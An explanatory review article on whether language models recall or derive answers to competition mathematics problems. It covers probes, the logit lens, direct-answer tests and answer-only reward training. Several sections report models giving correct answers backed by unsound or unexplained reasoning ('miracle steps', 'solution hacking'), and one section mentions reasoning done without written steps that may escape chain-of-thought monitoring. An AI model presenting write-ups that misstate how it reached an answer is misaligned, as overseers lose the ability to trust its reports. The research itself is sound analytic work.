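# Recalled or derived: what probing shows about how language models reach answers to competition mathematics problems

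## What is the difference between recalling an answer and deriving it, and what does a probe measure?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, and competition mathematics has become one of the standard tests of how well such a model reasons. But contest problems circulate on the web with their answers, and developers train models on web text, so a model that answers correctly may have worked the answer out or may have seen it in training. Developers mostly report the share of final answers that are correct. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this figure gives little help in finding out what process produced any single answer. Researchers have tried to separate the two cases by examining the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer, and by questioning the network under conditions that make working things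 out difficult. Both methods are called probing.

### One problem, four ways to get it right

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong school students in which every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. In the first problem of the 2025 contest, students had to find the sum of all integer bases $b>9$ for which $17_b$ divides $97_b$. In base $b$, these numerals mean $b+7$ and $9b+7$. Nine times $b+7$ is $9b+63$, so whenever $b+7$ divides $9b+7$, it also divides the difference, 56. Since $b+7$ must exceed 16, it can only be 28 or 56, so $b$ is 21 or 49 and the answer is 70.

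Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1* and LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2025 AIME I Solutions* both give essentially this argument. A test set on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, lists the problem with only its final answer. Any of these pages could enter the training data of a later model. That model could then get the problem right in four ways.

| | Sound write-up | Unsound write-up |
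|---|---|---|
| **Derived answer** | The model shows that $b+7$ must divide 56, lists the divisors and adds 21 and 49. | The model tries every base from 10 to 50, finds that 21 and 49 work, and declares without proof that no larger base does. |
| **Recalled answer** | The model has stored 70 as the answer to this problem. It writes out the divisor argument and ends on the stored number. | The model notes that $b+7$ must divide 9$b$ + 7, does nothing with the fact, and puts down 70. |

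The columns describe the text, so anyone who can follow the mathematics can tell which column a solution belongs in. The rows describe what caused the answer, which can't be determined from the text alone, because the two sound solutions could be identical word for word. A bad argument doesn't prove that the model recalled the answer either, since the search through bases 10 to 50 is a real computation with a gap at the end. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls an unexplained jump like the one to 70 a miracle step. That jump looks more like recall, but the model might have done the work without writing it down.

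Recall means producing an answer because training stored the problem and its answer, or a near copy of them. Derivation means computing the answer from the problem as stated, whether or not the model writes out the steps. A problem is contaminated if the training data contained it, whether or not the model recalls the answer. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, use the term for test sets that end up in the training text, and He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MemLens*, extend it to reworded copies. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which training Llama 2 on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, raised its accuracy from 45–55% to nearly 89%. A problem is fresh if it was published after the model's training data was collected.

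Several papers define memorisation more narrowly than recall. Nwadike et al. use the word only for reproducing a token sequence almost exactly. He et al. give two formal definitions. A training text is *extractably* memorised if some prompt makes the model output it verbatim, with a probability clearly higher than that of any alternative. It is *discoverably* memorised if the model, given a long enough opening, completes the rest exactly with high probability. Testing the AIME problem for discoverable memorisation would mean giving the model the first half of the statement and checking whether it reproduces the second half word for word. A model could fail this test because it has lost the wording, but still associate the gist of the problem with the answer 70.

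### Storing an answer and using it

A stored answer need not be the reason for a correct one. Magar and Schwartz tested this in a controlled setting with BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in masked words. They mixed labelled examples from a classification task into Wikipedia text, trained BERT on the mixture, and then trained it further on the task itself. Half of the task's test examples had gone into the mixture with their labels (*seen*) and half had stayed out (*unseen*). Because they made the split at random, a gap between the halves has to come from exposure. They measured two gaps:

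$$\text{mem} = \text{acc}_{\text{fill-in}}(\text{seen}) - \text{acc}_{\text{fill-in}}(\text{unseen}), \qquad \text{expl} = \text{acc}_{\text{task}}(\text{seen}) - \text{acc}_{\text{task}}(\text{unseen}).$$

Fill-in accuracy, tested before the further training, measures whether BERT can supply an example's masked label. Task accuracy, tested afterwards, measures whether BERT classifies the example correctly. So *mem* measures memorisation, and *expl* measures exploitation, the benefit of the stored label.

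Memorisation and exploitation did not always match. With 200 copies of each contaminated example in a small corpus, memorisation reached 60% and exploitation almost 40%. With 100 copies in a corpus of 600 million Wikipedia tokens, memorisation was 15% and exploitation under 1%, so the model had stored labels that made almost no difference to its performance. When the contaminated examples came early in training, exploitation rose as high as 17% and exceeded memorisation, so the model was benefiting from labels that the fill-in test only partly detected. Magar and Schwartz therefore treat *mem* as a lower bound on what a model has stored.

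These were small models sorting short texts into a handful of classes, so the percentages should not be applied to a current model doing competition mathematics, but the distinction still applies. Exploitation is a difference between two groups of examples. For a single problem, the corresponding question is whether the model would have answered correctly if the problem had never been in its training data. A strong model can have the answer 70 stored and still derive it, particularly on the easiest problem of the contest. A correct answer to a contaminated problem therefore doesn't establish that the model recalled it.

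### Mixed cases

Most solutions combine recall and derivation. The derivation above uses the rule that a number dividing two others also divides their difference, and a model that applies this rule has presumably memorized it, as a student has. The answer is still derived, because even if the model recalls the rule, it works out the answer from the problem as stated.

A recalled method is harder to classify. If $97_b$ is changed to $87_b$, the same subtraction gives $8(b+7)-(8b+7)=49$, so $b+7$ must be 49 and the answer is 42. A model that has stored only the original problem and its answer, 70, gets this variant wrong, while one that has stored the method gets it right. Nwadike and colleagues note that after three school-level word problems of one type, solving the fourth may take real multi-step reasoning, but after 10,000, solving the next can become a matter of completing a familiar pattern.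 They place such pattern completion under "comprehension", between memorisation and reasoning, and call its source task contamination, as opposed to contamination with the test items themselves. By the definitions above, the answer 42 is derived because the model computed it from the new numbers, but it is weak evidence of the ingenuity that the contest is meant to test.

A model that replies only "70" may still have derived the answer by listing the divisors of 56 internally. Recall and derivation can also both contribute to an answer, as when a faint memory of 70 settles a calculation that had left 70 and another number about equally likely. In such a case it makes more sense to ask how much the stored answer raised the chance of a correct response than to label the response as either recalled or derived.

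### What happens inside the model

A model of this kind handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out the standard design, the transformer. An embedding table first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an *attention* block collects information from the current and earlier positions in the text, a *feedforward* block transforms the result, and each block adds its output to the vector it received. If $h_\ell$ is the vector going into layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is everything that layer contributes, then

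$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one token position after one layer, so a 60-token problem in a 36-layer model has 2,160 hidden states. After the last layer, the *unembedding* matrix $W_U$ converts the final hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

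This design has no separate parts for memory and calculation. Ferrando and colleagues note that other researchers have likened the feedforward block to a lookup table, in which some weights detect a pattern in the input and others output the information associated with it. Every layer has a feedforward block, and these blocks also take part in any arithmetic the model does. So if the hidden states show a difference between recall and derivation, it must be in what information the vectors contain and when that information appears.

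Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces before its answer. A single pass through the model has a fixed number of layers, and Nwadike and colleagues argue from complexity theory that it can't in general carry out a search whose length depends on the problem. Writing down intermediate results avoids this limit, because each written token becomes input for the next pass.

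### Training that rewards only the answer

Developers teach models to write long chains of reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In mathematics, a simple program can assign the reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual rule, which gives a positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise.

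DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the details of an influential case. For each question the model under training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts. A checker compared each final answer with the known one and assigned a reward $r_i$. The training algorithm then computed how far each attempt stood above or below its group,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})},$$

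and shifted the model towards attempts with a positive $A_i$ and away from the rest. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts at the AIME problem end in 70, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each of the four gets roughly +1.73 and each of the other twelve about −0.58. If three of the four contain the divisor argument and the fourth jumps to 70 from nowhere, all four still get +1.73. DeepSeek-AI did add a second reward of equal weight, but it only checked that the model put its reasoning between the designated tags. The company deliberately placed no constraint on the reasoning itself, and it avoided neural networks as graders because models learn to exploit them.

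The method raised average accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This kind of training rewards a sound argument only to the extent that it makes the right number more likely, and a memorised number does that too.

### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's hidden states. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes for image-recognition networks. They fitted a separate classifier, $\text{softmax}(Wh + c)$, to the activations $h$ at each layer without changing the network, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. In one network, the probes' error in naming the object in a picture fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured.

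With only two classes, say "seen in training" and "fresh", the formula becomes

$$p(\text{seen}) = \sigma(w\cdot h + c), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ are all that the probe learns. Take hidden states of two numbers instead of the usual thousands, and suppose training has settled on $w=(2,-1)$ and $c=-0.5$. A problem with hidden state $(1.0,\,0.2)$ scores $2.0-0.2-0.5=1.3$, which $\sigma$ turns into 0.79. One with hidden state $(0.1,\,0.6)$ scores −0.9, or 0.29. The probe leans towards "seen" in the first case and "fresh" in the second.

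Researchers train a probe on labelled examples and test it on labelled examples held out from training. They often report the result as the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1.0 means perfect separation. Suppose three held-out seen problems score 0.79, 0.65 and 0.45, and two fresh ones score 0.55 and 0.29. The seen problem scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

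What a probe can measure depends on its labels. Belinkov stresses in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that a probe's score depends on the classifier and the labelled data as well as on the model under study. Nobody can look up whether a given answer was recalled, so researchers label something they can establish, such as whether a problem came out before or after the model did. A probe trained on those labels can at best detect contamination. Magar and Schwartz's results show that a model can be trained on test data without using it to answer, and Belinkov adds that a high score doesn't establish whether the model itself uses the information the probe found.

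### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no labels and no training. It applies the model's own output step to a hidden state from partway up the stack, as though the remaining layers did not exist. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U,$$

where LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model applies before its output anyway. Leave the rescaling out for a toy example and let the vocabulary consist of the digits 7, 4 and 1, with unembedding vectors $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$. An early hidden state of $(0.2,\,0.6)$ gives the logits 0.4, 1.2 and 0.8, and the softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32. At this depth the lens favours 4. A later hidden state of $(1.6,\,0.3)$ gives 3.2, 0.6 and 1.9, hence 0.74, 0.06 and 0.20, and the lens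 now favours 7, the first digit of 70. Plotting such readings layer by layer shows when a digit takes the lead.

He and colleagues use a version for numerical answers that keeps only the digits. For each digit $d$, they add up the probability of all tokens that stand for $d$ and divide by the total for all ten digits. This makes the digits easy to compare, but the rescaled figures always add up to 100%, so they can look like a confident guess even if the digits together hold only 1% of the probability at some early layer.

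The logit lens relies on early layers representing tokens in the same way as the last layer, and in some models they don't. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. Their tuned lens trains a correction for each layer, $\text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$, so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. A digit that appears early in a raw logit-lens plot is therefore weaker evidence in some models than in others.

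### Two senses of "probing"

For Alain and Bengio, and for Belinkov, probing means training a classifier on hidden states. He et al. use the term slightly more broadly when they class the logit lens as "representation probing". Part of the literature on language models instead follows the older, everyday sense of "probing", which is questioning someone closely. Magar and Schwartz modelled their fill-in measure on "factual probing", in which researchers give a model a sentence with a gap and see what it supplies. Mang et al.'s "direct answer probing" belongs with these methods because it examines the model's answers, not its hidden states. They forbid the model to write any reasoning, have it generate a ranked list of candidate final answers, and check whether the right one is among them.

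Using *probe* only for the classifier and *direct-answer test* for Mang and colleagues' procedure avoids confusing two methods whose results can disagree. A probe may identify the AIME problem as one the model has seen, even though the model cannot produce 70 when asked. A model whose training data never contained the problem may still answer 70 on a direct-answer test if its layers can work through the divisors of 56 in a single pass.

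## What links recalled answers to correct but unsound solutions?

Training that rewards only the final answer gives a recalled answer the same reward as a derived one, so solutions with a correct answer but unsound reasoning might be a sign of recall. Many papers call such solutions false positives.

The best-known evidence for the link comes from *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, the source of the direct-answer test. Yuan, Mang and colleagues sorted a model's unsound solutions by hand, then tested whether the model could produce the answers without writing any reasoning. Their October 2025 preprint reported a "strong association" between miracle steps and memorisation. The version published in July 2026 at ACL, a leading language-processing conference, makes a broader and more cautious claim.

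### Six ways to be right with a bad argument

Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 9,000 problems. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. After training, it wrote 680 responses to 170 problems from four test sets: AIME 2024, the easier AMC 2023 contest, MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Four annotators read the responses and found 131 that had the right answer but an unsound argument. They sorted these into six types.

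| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralisation | The model checks a few cases and asserts a general rule. | It tries the bases from 10 to 50, finds 21 and 49, and declares that no others exist. |
| Outcome irrelevance | The mistake doesn't affect the quantity that the problem asks for. | It loses the imaginary part of a number, but the problem asks only for the real part. |
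| Neglected operational preconditions | The model takes a step without checking that the step is valid. | It divides by a variable that might be zero. |
| Unverified assumptions | The argument relies on a structure that the model hasn't proved. | It assumes that a maximum occurs where all the variables are equal. |
| Numerical coincidence | A wrong calculation happens to give the right number. | It finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the problem asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way. |
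| Miracle step | A correct value appears that nothing before it justifies. | It solves a wrong equation, gets $x=-827$, and writes $x=73$ in the next line. |

Only 21 of the 131 cases, or 16%, were miracle steps. In most of the others, the written steps show how the model reached the right answer. In one problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. The point is at $(-7,-1)$ after six rounds, and the task is to find where it started. The model counted each move as a round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. It still got the correct answer, $(-7,-1)$, because one round takes $(x,y)$ to $(-x,\,2-y)$ and a second takes it back, so any even number of rounds leaves the point where it started. The argument is wrong, but the answer follows from the steps, so a stored answer isn't needed to explain it.

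The answer in a miracle step must come from somewhere other than the written steps, which lead to a different number or to none. Miracle steps are therefore the natural place to look for recall.

### Asking for the answer alone

The direct-answer test finds candidate answers with beam search, a method for finding likely continuations without trying all of them. The prompt contains the problem and an instruction to give only the final answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible first token, and the search keeps the most probable ones. It then considers the possible next tokens after each, multiplies the probabilities along each sequence, and again keeps only the most probable sequences. This repeats until the answers are complete, producing a ranked list. Yuan and colleagues took the top 64 answers and counted a hit if the right one was among them.

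Suppose the search keeps only two partial answers at a time on the AIME problem with the answer 70. The model gives 7 a probability of 0.30 as the first digit and 4 a probability of 0.25. After 7 it gives 0 a probability of 0.5, and after 4 it gives 2 a probability of 0.8. The complete answers then score $0.30\times0.5=0.15$ for 70 and $0.25\times0.8=0.20$ for 42. The model's top answer is 42, which is wrong, but the test records a hit because 70 is on the list. With 64 places on the list, a hit can mean anything from a confident correct answer to a number the model ranks 64th.

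The test found the right answer for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the test set. It did so for 83% of problems on which the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% of problems with other types of unsound solution. Yuan and colleagues call this a probing experiment, but it doesn't examine the model's hidden states.

### How much weight the 20-point gap can bear

Blind guessing would do far worse than these hit rates. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 integers, so 64 different random guesses would include it 6.4% of the time. But if a model has worked out only that the answer is below 100, 64 different guesses in that range would include it 64% of the time. Some answers in MATH500 and OlympiadBench are fractions or expressions, which have no such simple baseline.

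The gap between 83% and 63% is also of little use for identifying miracle steps. A hit is only about 1.3 times as likely for a miracle-step problem as for another unsound one. Before the test, the chance that an unsound solution is a miracle step is 21 in 131, or 16%. After a hit, it becomes

$$\frac{21\times0.83}{21\times0.83+110\times0.63}\approx 20\%.$$

A miss is slightly more informative and lowers the chance to about 8%. The right answer was also available to the model for most of the other unsound solutions, so having an answer available doesn't usually lead to a miracle step.

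Whether the gap could be an accident depends on how many cases lie behind each percentage. If 21 miracle steps and 110 other solutions do, the usual test divides the gap by its expected random variation:

$$z=\frac{0.83-0.63}{\sqrt{0.66\times0.34\times\left(\frac{1}{21}+\frac{1}{110}\right)}}\approx 1.8.$$

Researchers commonly require a value of about 2 before ruling out chance, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The 83% can't be a share of 21 cases, because 17 of 21 is 81% and 18 of 21 is 86%. It could be 15 of 18 distinct problems, among other possibilities. Counting problems makes more sense than counting solutions, since the direct-answer test gives one result per problem however many times the model attempts it, but counting this way makes the sample even smaller.

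Yuan and colleagues also have a much larger set of unsound solutions by the same answer-trained model, with 175 miracle steps, 232 neglected preconditions, 213 unverified assumptions and 67 cases of outcome irrelevance. If the figures of 83% and 63% came from these four groups and the cases were independent, $z$ would be about 4.9, which would all but rule out chance. Repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent, so the evidence would be weaker than that.

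Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro model judged the solutions in this larger set. To check its judgments, human experts labelled 859 solutions with correct answers. Gemini flagged 295 of the 304 that the experts considered unsound, but also 93 of the 555 that they considered sound. Yuan and colleagues cite a precision of 98.1% and conclude that Gemini wrongly flags very few solutions. However, that figure is the share of Gemini's "sound" verdicts that the experts agreed with, and they agreed with 76% of its "unsound" verdicts. A larger sample would therefore reduce the random error but include some mislabelled cases.

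### Where else the answer could come from

If the gap is real, it supports the claim that the model got these answers from outside the written argument, but it doesn't establish that they came from the training data. A miracle step is a right answer that the written steps don't produce, so the model must have got it some other way. Whatever that way was, direct-answer hits should be more common on those problems.

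Yuan and colleagues weigh three alternatives to memorisation: the problems may be easy, the answers may be guessable, or the model may be approximating. Ease is the least convincing explanation for miracle steps, because the model had just failed to write a valid derivation of the same answer. It remains possible, since a model can calculate an answer correctly in its layers and still explain it badly. Guessing is more plausible where the problem restricts the answer, for example to a small whole number or a divisor of some number in the statement. Approximation would normally fail on a contest that demands an exact integer, but the list has 64 places, which makes up for much of the imprecision. An estimate that is good to within 30 either way leaves only 61 integers, all of which fit on the list. Shortening the list to one candidate would remove most of this leeway, though a model could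 still compute some answers exactly without writing anything down.

The revised abstract reflects this uncertainty by linking miracle steps to "answer-recall shortcuts, including memorization from pretraining", which makes memorisation one of several possible shortcuts. Yuan and colleagues describe the link as correlational, and write in their limitations that it "remains indirect without full training-data provenance". Alibaba hasn't released a record showing which of the 170 problems Qwen3 had seen, but repeating the test on problems the model could not have seen would help. If miracle steps and direct-answer hits went together just as strongly on those problems, memorisation would not be needed to explain the connection.

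Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, report something close to this. They cut a model's written reasoning at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and had the model answer immediately several times at each point. If the share of answers that match the model's final one rises gradually, the writing contributed to the result. They call it premature confidence when the share is high from the start, meaning the model had settled on the answer before it wrote anything. At the 0% mark, their procedure is much like a direct-answer test that accepts only the model's actual replies instead of a list of 64.

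Another model then searched the full reasoning for flaws. On CSQA, a test of everyday knowledge, 12.5% of correct solutions with premature confidence contained a flaw, compared with 3.7% of those in which confidence grew gradually. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern, but this comparison is better because both groups contain only correct answers. But CSQA is an old public test, so its answers could be in the training data.

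Recall is easier to exclude in Countdown, where the task is to combine given numbers into a target, for example to reach 936 from 467, 55 and 524 ($467+524-55$). There are so many possible puzzles that a model is unlikely to have stored the answer to any particular one. On 100 puzzles, Gai and colleagues found logical shortcuts in 37.3% of prematurely confident solutions and 11.8% of the rest. These figures exaggerate the effect because, for Countdown, the researchers measured agreement with the correct answer rather than the model's own. A solution that is wrong throughout therefore also produces a flat line and can be classed as premature. Among correct solutions, the rates were 13.3% and 6.2%. With at most 100 solutions in total, those percentages reflect only a few flawed ones, so the result at best suggests that early answers and careless arguments can be linked without a stored answer.

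### Rewarding the argument as well as the answer

Yuan and colleagues also tried to use training to eliminate miracle steps. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem, with points for strategy, the necessary calculations and connecting them to the conclusion. The researchers trained a second copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to mark solutions by these schemes, and its mark replaced the reward of 1 or 0. Under the new reward, a solution that jumps from $x=-827$ to $x=73$ loses the points for the missing steps.

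Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113 and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167, while cases of outcome irrelevance rose from 67 to 118. Yuan and colleagues attribute the rise to longer solutions, which include more checks and so more places for a harmless slip. The trained model also did better on a stricter measure, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts is both correct and rated sound by Gemini. On AIME 2024, this rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

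The fall in miracle steps is probably smaller than these counts suggest, because they leave out every solution that Gemini gave full marks under the marking scheme. Yuan and colleagues reason that a reward based on marks can't correct a flaw that the marking doesn't detect. But the new training pushes the model towards solutions that earn full marks, so if the model learned to write unsound solutions that satisfy the scheme, the counts would leave them out. Some unsound solutions do satisfy such a scheme, since 17.6% of the solutions that the small trained marker gave ten out of ten were unsound.

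The experts' labels have no such exclusion. The experts judged 152 of the answer-trained model's 403 correct solutions unsound, and 153 of the 457 from the model trained on marks. The unsound share fell only from 38% to 33%, a difference that chance could easily produce, while the number of sound solutions rose from 251 to 304. Yuan and colleagues collected these labels to test Gemini, not to compare the two models. The labels also don't separate out miracle steps, so those may have become much rarer while other flaws became more common.

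Even if miracle steps really did become rarer, the model might recall just as many answers, because the marker reads only the text and a recalled answer can come with a sound write-up. Training on marks could teach a model to derive more answers or to write fuller arguments around the answers it already has, and either would make miracle steps rarer and solutions longer. The increase in correct answers on all four test sets somewhat favours the first explanation, because a better write-up of a recalled answer doesn't add correct answers. Repeating the direct-answer test on the retrained model would show whether it could still recall the old answers, and comparing its accuracy on seen and fresh problems would show whether it still benefited from them.

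*FAPO* (2025), another study of rewards, suggests that unsound solutions help early in training, when they let a model reach correct answers that it can't yet justify. Rewarding them at that stage brings rapid gains, but later the same reward keeps the model from moving on to proper solutions. On this account, an unsound solution can be an unfinished attempt at derivation, with no stored answer involved.

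### How common are unsound solutions?

In 2025, *FAPO* reported unreliable reasoning in 20% to 40% of correct solutions across several models, using the open model Qwen3-32B as judge. The share also depended on problem difficulty. In the experts' labels from Yuan and colleagues, 14% of correct solutions to MATH500 problems were unsound, compared with 41% for AIME, 45% for AMC and 53% for OlympiadBench.

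Larger models made the same kinds of mistake. Yuan and colleagues gave a set of especially troublesome problems to four leading models of September 2025 and had human annotators check every response. One problem asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy

$$(1+2a)(2+2b)(2a+b)=32ab.$$

A sound solution uses the fact that a sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. The three factors are then at least $2\sqrt{2a}$, $4\sqrt{b}$ and $2\sqrt{2ab}$. These bounds multiply to $32ab$, so equality must hold in each, which forces $a=\tfrac12$ and $b=1$ as the only pair. Claude 4 Sonnet found this pair by trial, tried some other values without success and declared the pair unique. Its answer was right, and it had done real work to find the pair, but it hadn't shown that there was only one. Another model, o4-mini, had a higher rate of unsound solutions, but it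 often wrote so tersely that the annotators had trouble following its steps, so some of the apparent gaps may have been only in the writing.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied what they call solution hacking, in which a model gets the right answer but replaces the step that the problem is meant to test with a shortcut. One type, answer guessing, is close to recall. The model proposes an answer, often from memory, and checks that it fits the conditions without ruling out other answers. The researchers tested eleven models from 2025 and 2026 on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems at the level of olympiads and of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard expert-written questions. The share of correct answers that came from shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview to 44.1% for the older GPT-4.1. It was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and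 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

In mathematics, models took shortcuts in 0.5% of solutions to easy problems, 38.3% at competition level and 41.3% on HLE, counting solutions with wrong answers. Models therefore take shortcuts mostly when a problem is hard for them, which would be true whether they were recalling answers or working by trial and error.

A panel of three models did the judging, and its errors affect how these numbers should be read. PhD-level experts had labelled a sample of solutions, of which they considered 35% to be hacks. The panel caught 61% of these and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, because the panel missed more hacks than it invented. That holds for a sample with many hacks, but not in general. If $\pi$ is the true share of hacks, a panel with these error rates will report

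$$0.61\,\pi+0.17\,(1-\pi),$$

which is more than $\pi$ whenever $\pi$ is below about 30%. The panel evidently raises fewer false alarms on easy problems, where it flagged almost nothing, but for the stronger models its rates could be too high as well as too low. The comparison between models also has a tilt. No model judged its own solutions, so three of the eleven faced only two judges, both of whom had to agree on a hack, while any two of three judges sufficed for the others. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, with the lowest rate, was one of those three.

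Solution hacking is also a wider category than unsoundness. In one case that Ren and colleagues describe, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched for the answer instead of using the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a match proves the answer is correct. By the definitions used here, the model derived the answer soundly.

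Ren and colleagues also instructed models not to take shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the strictest instruction lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the models declined 27.3% of the time. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell from 41.2% to 35.2%. Of the 13.3 points of lost accuracy, 7.3 had come from shortcuts and 6.0 from solutions that the judges would have accepted. The instruction removed most of the shortcut answers, but Ren and colleagues could not tell how many of those the models had recalled. A ban on guessing also stops a model from using a good guess of its own.

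A stricter definition of error gives much lower numbers. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 237 solutions by three leading models to physics questions from HLE. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. In 22 of these, the error didn't affect the conclusion, because the model had repaired it, it was in an abandoned attempt or a side remark, or the calculation gave the same answer despite it. Only two of the 154 lacked a valid argument for their answer. But Yeadon and colleagues looked for false statements, and did not count a plausible claim as an error just because the model didn't support it. A solution that jumped straight to the right answer could therefore pass, so the count of two may leave out the solutions in which recall would be easiest to suspect.

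*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many defects a jury of models found in solutions to competition problems from AIME 2026. The models look for defects independently, and the system then combines their findings into a joint verdict. Solutions with correct answers had an average of 0.99 defects, of which 0.17 were fatal, while solutions with wrong answers had 4.86, of which 2.31 were fatal. An average of 0.17 fatal defects per solution means that at most about 17% of the solutions with correct answers contained one. Wang and colleagues tested how well the jury finds faulty steps, but not whether it is right about which defects are fatal.

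## Does an answer available without written reasoning have to be memorised?

In Yuan and colleagues' direct-answer test, the model gave the right answer to 83% of miracle-step problems and 63% of those with other unsound solutions. It may have worked out these answers without writing any steps, so the results don't show that it remembered them. The AIME problem with the answer 70, for example, takes only a handful of steps, and a model with dozens of layers might complete them all before it produces the first digit.

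### Solving problems without writing

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, correctly answered 45% of 907 fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately. About 600 of the problems came from MATHCOUNTS, a contest for US middle-school students, and about 250 from Hungarian high-school contests. Another 40 or so came from a tournament held after the model's training data was collected. Most of the older problems were probably in that data, but usually not next to their answers.

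The best evidence that the model was working the answers out is that its accuracy fell smoothly as the problems got harder. But on older AIME, AMC and MATH problems, it got 80–90% right without writing anything, and difficulty made no visible difference. That suggests recall, because a stored answer should be about as easy to retrieve for a hard problem as for an easy one. However, Opus 4.5 rated the difficulty itself. If it rated problems as hard because it found them hard, the smooth decline is less informative.

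Accuracy also rose, from 45% to 51%, when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, and dots or dummy Latin text worked about as well. Changing how the prompt described this meaningless filler made almost no difference. Filler contains no information about the problem, but each extra token gives the model another position at which to process what it has already read. The improvement therefore fits well with the model calculating its answers, although the extra processing might also help it retrieve stored ones.

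OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models solved this way would take about 6 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute made these estimates, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Students have three hours for the 15 AIME problems, an average of 12 minutes each. If the institute's test problems were new to the model, an immediate answer to an AIME problem is now only weak evidence of recall.

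Small models can do less without written reasoning. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With no written reasoning, the largest got about 20% of grade-school problems right in English. They also scored how often a model could answer from part of its written reasoning, before the answer appeared there. In English, the largest model scored 0.53 on the grade-school problems and 0.06 on AIME problems. Yuan and colleagues' model had only 4 billion parameters, so it is less likely than a leading model to have calculated AIME answers internally, although a rough estimate could have helped it choose from their list of 64 candidates.

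Much of a model's ability to reason without written steps seems to come from pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning of this kind to lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning more accurate text prediction. That link doesn't show whether a model derives its answers or recalls them, because memorising more text also improves prediction. The same study found that some changes to a model's architecture help too, which fits derivation somewhat better, since a new architecture doesn't add answers to the training data.

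### Trying to read the hidden steps

If a model works out an answer internally, its hidden states should contain some of the intermediate results. One way to look for them is with a natural-language autoencoder, which consists of two additional language models. The first describes a hidden state in words, and the second tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which pushes the first model to include information the second can use.

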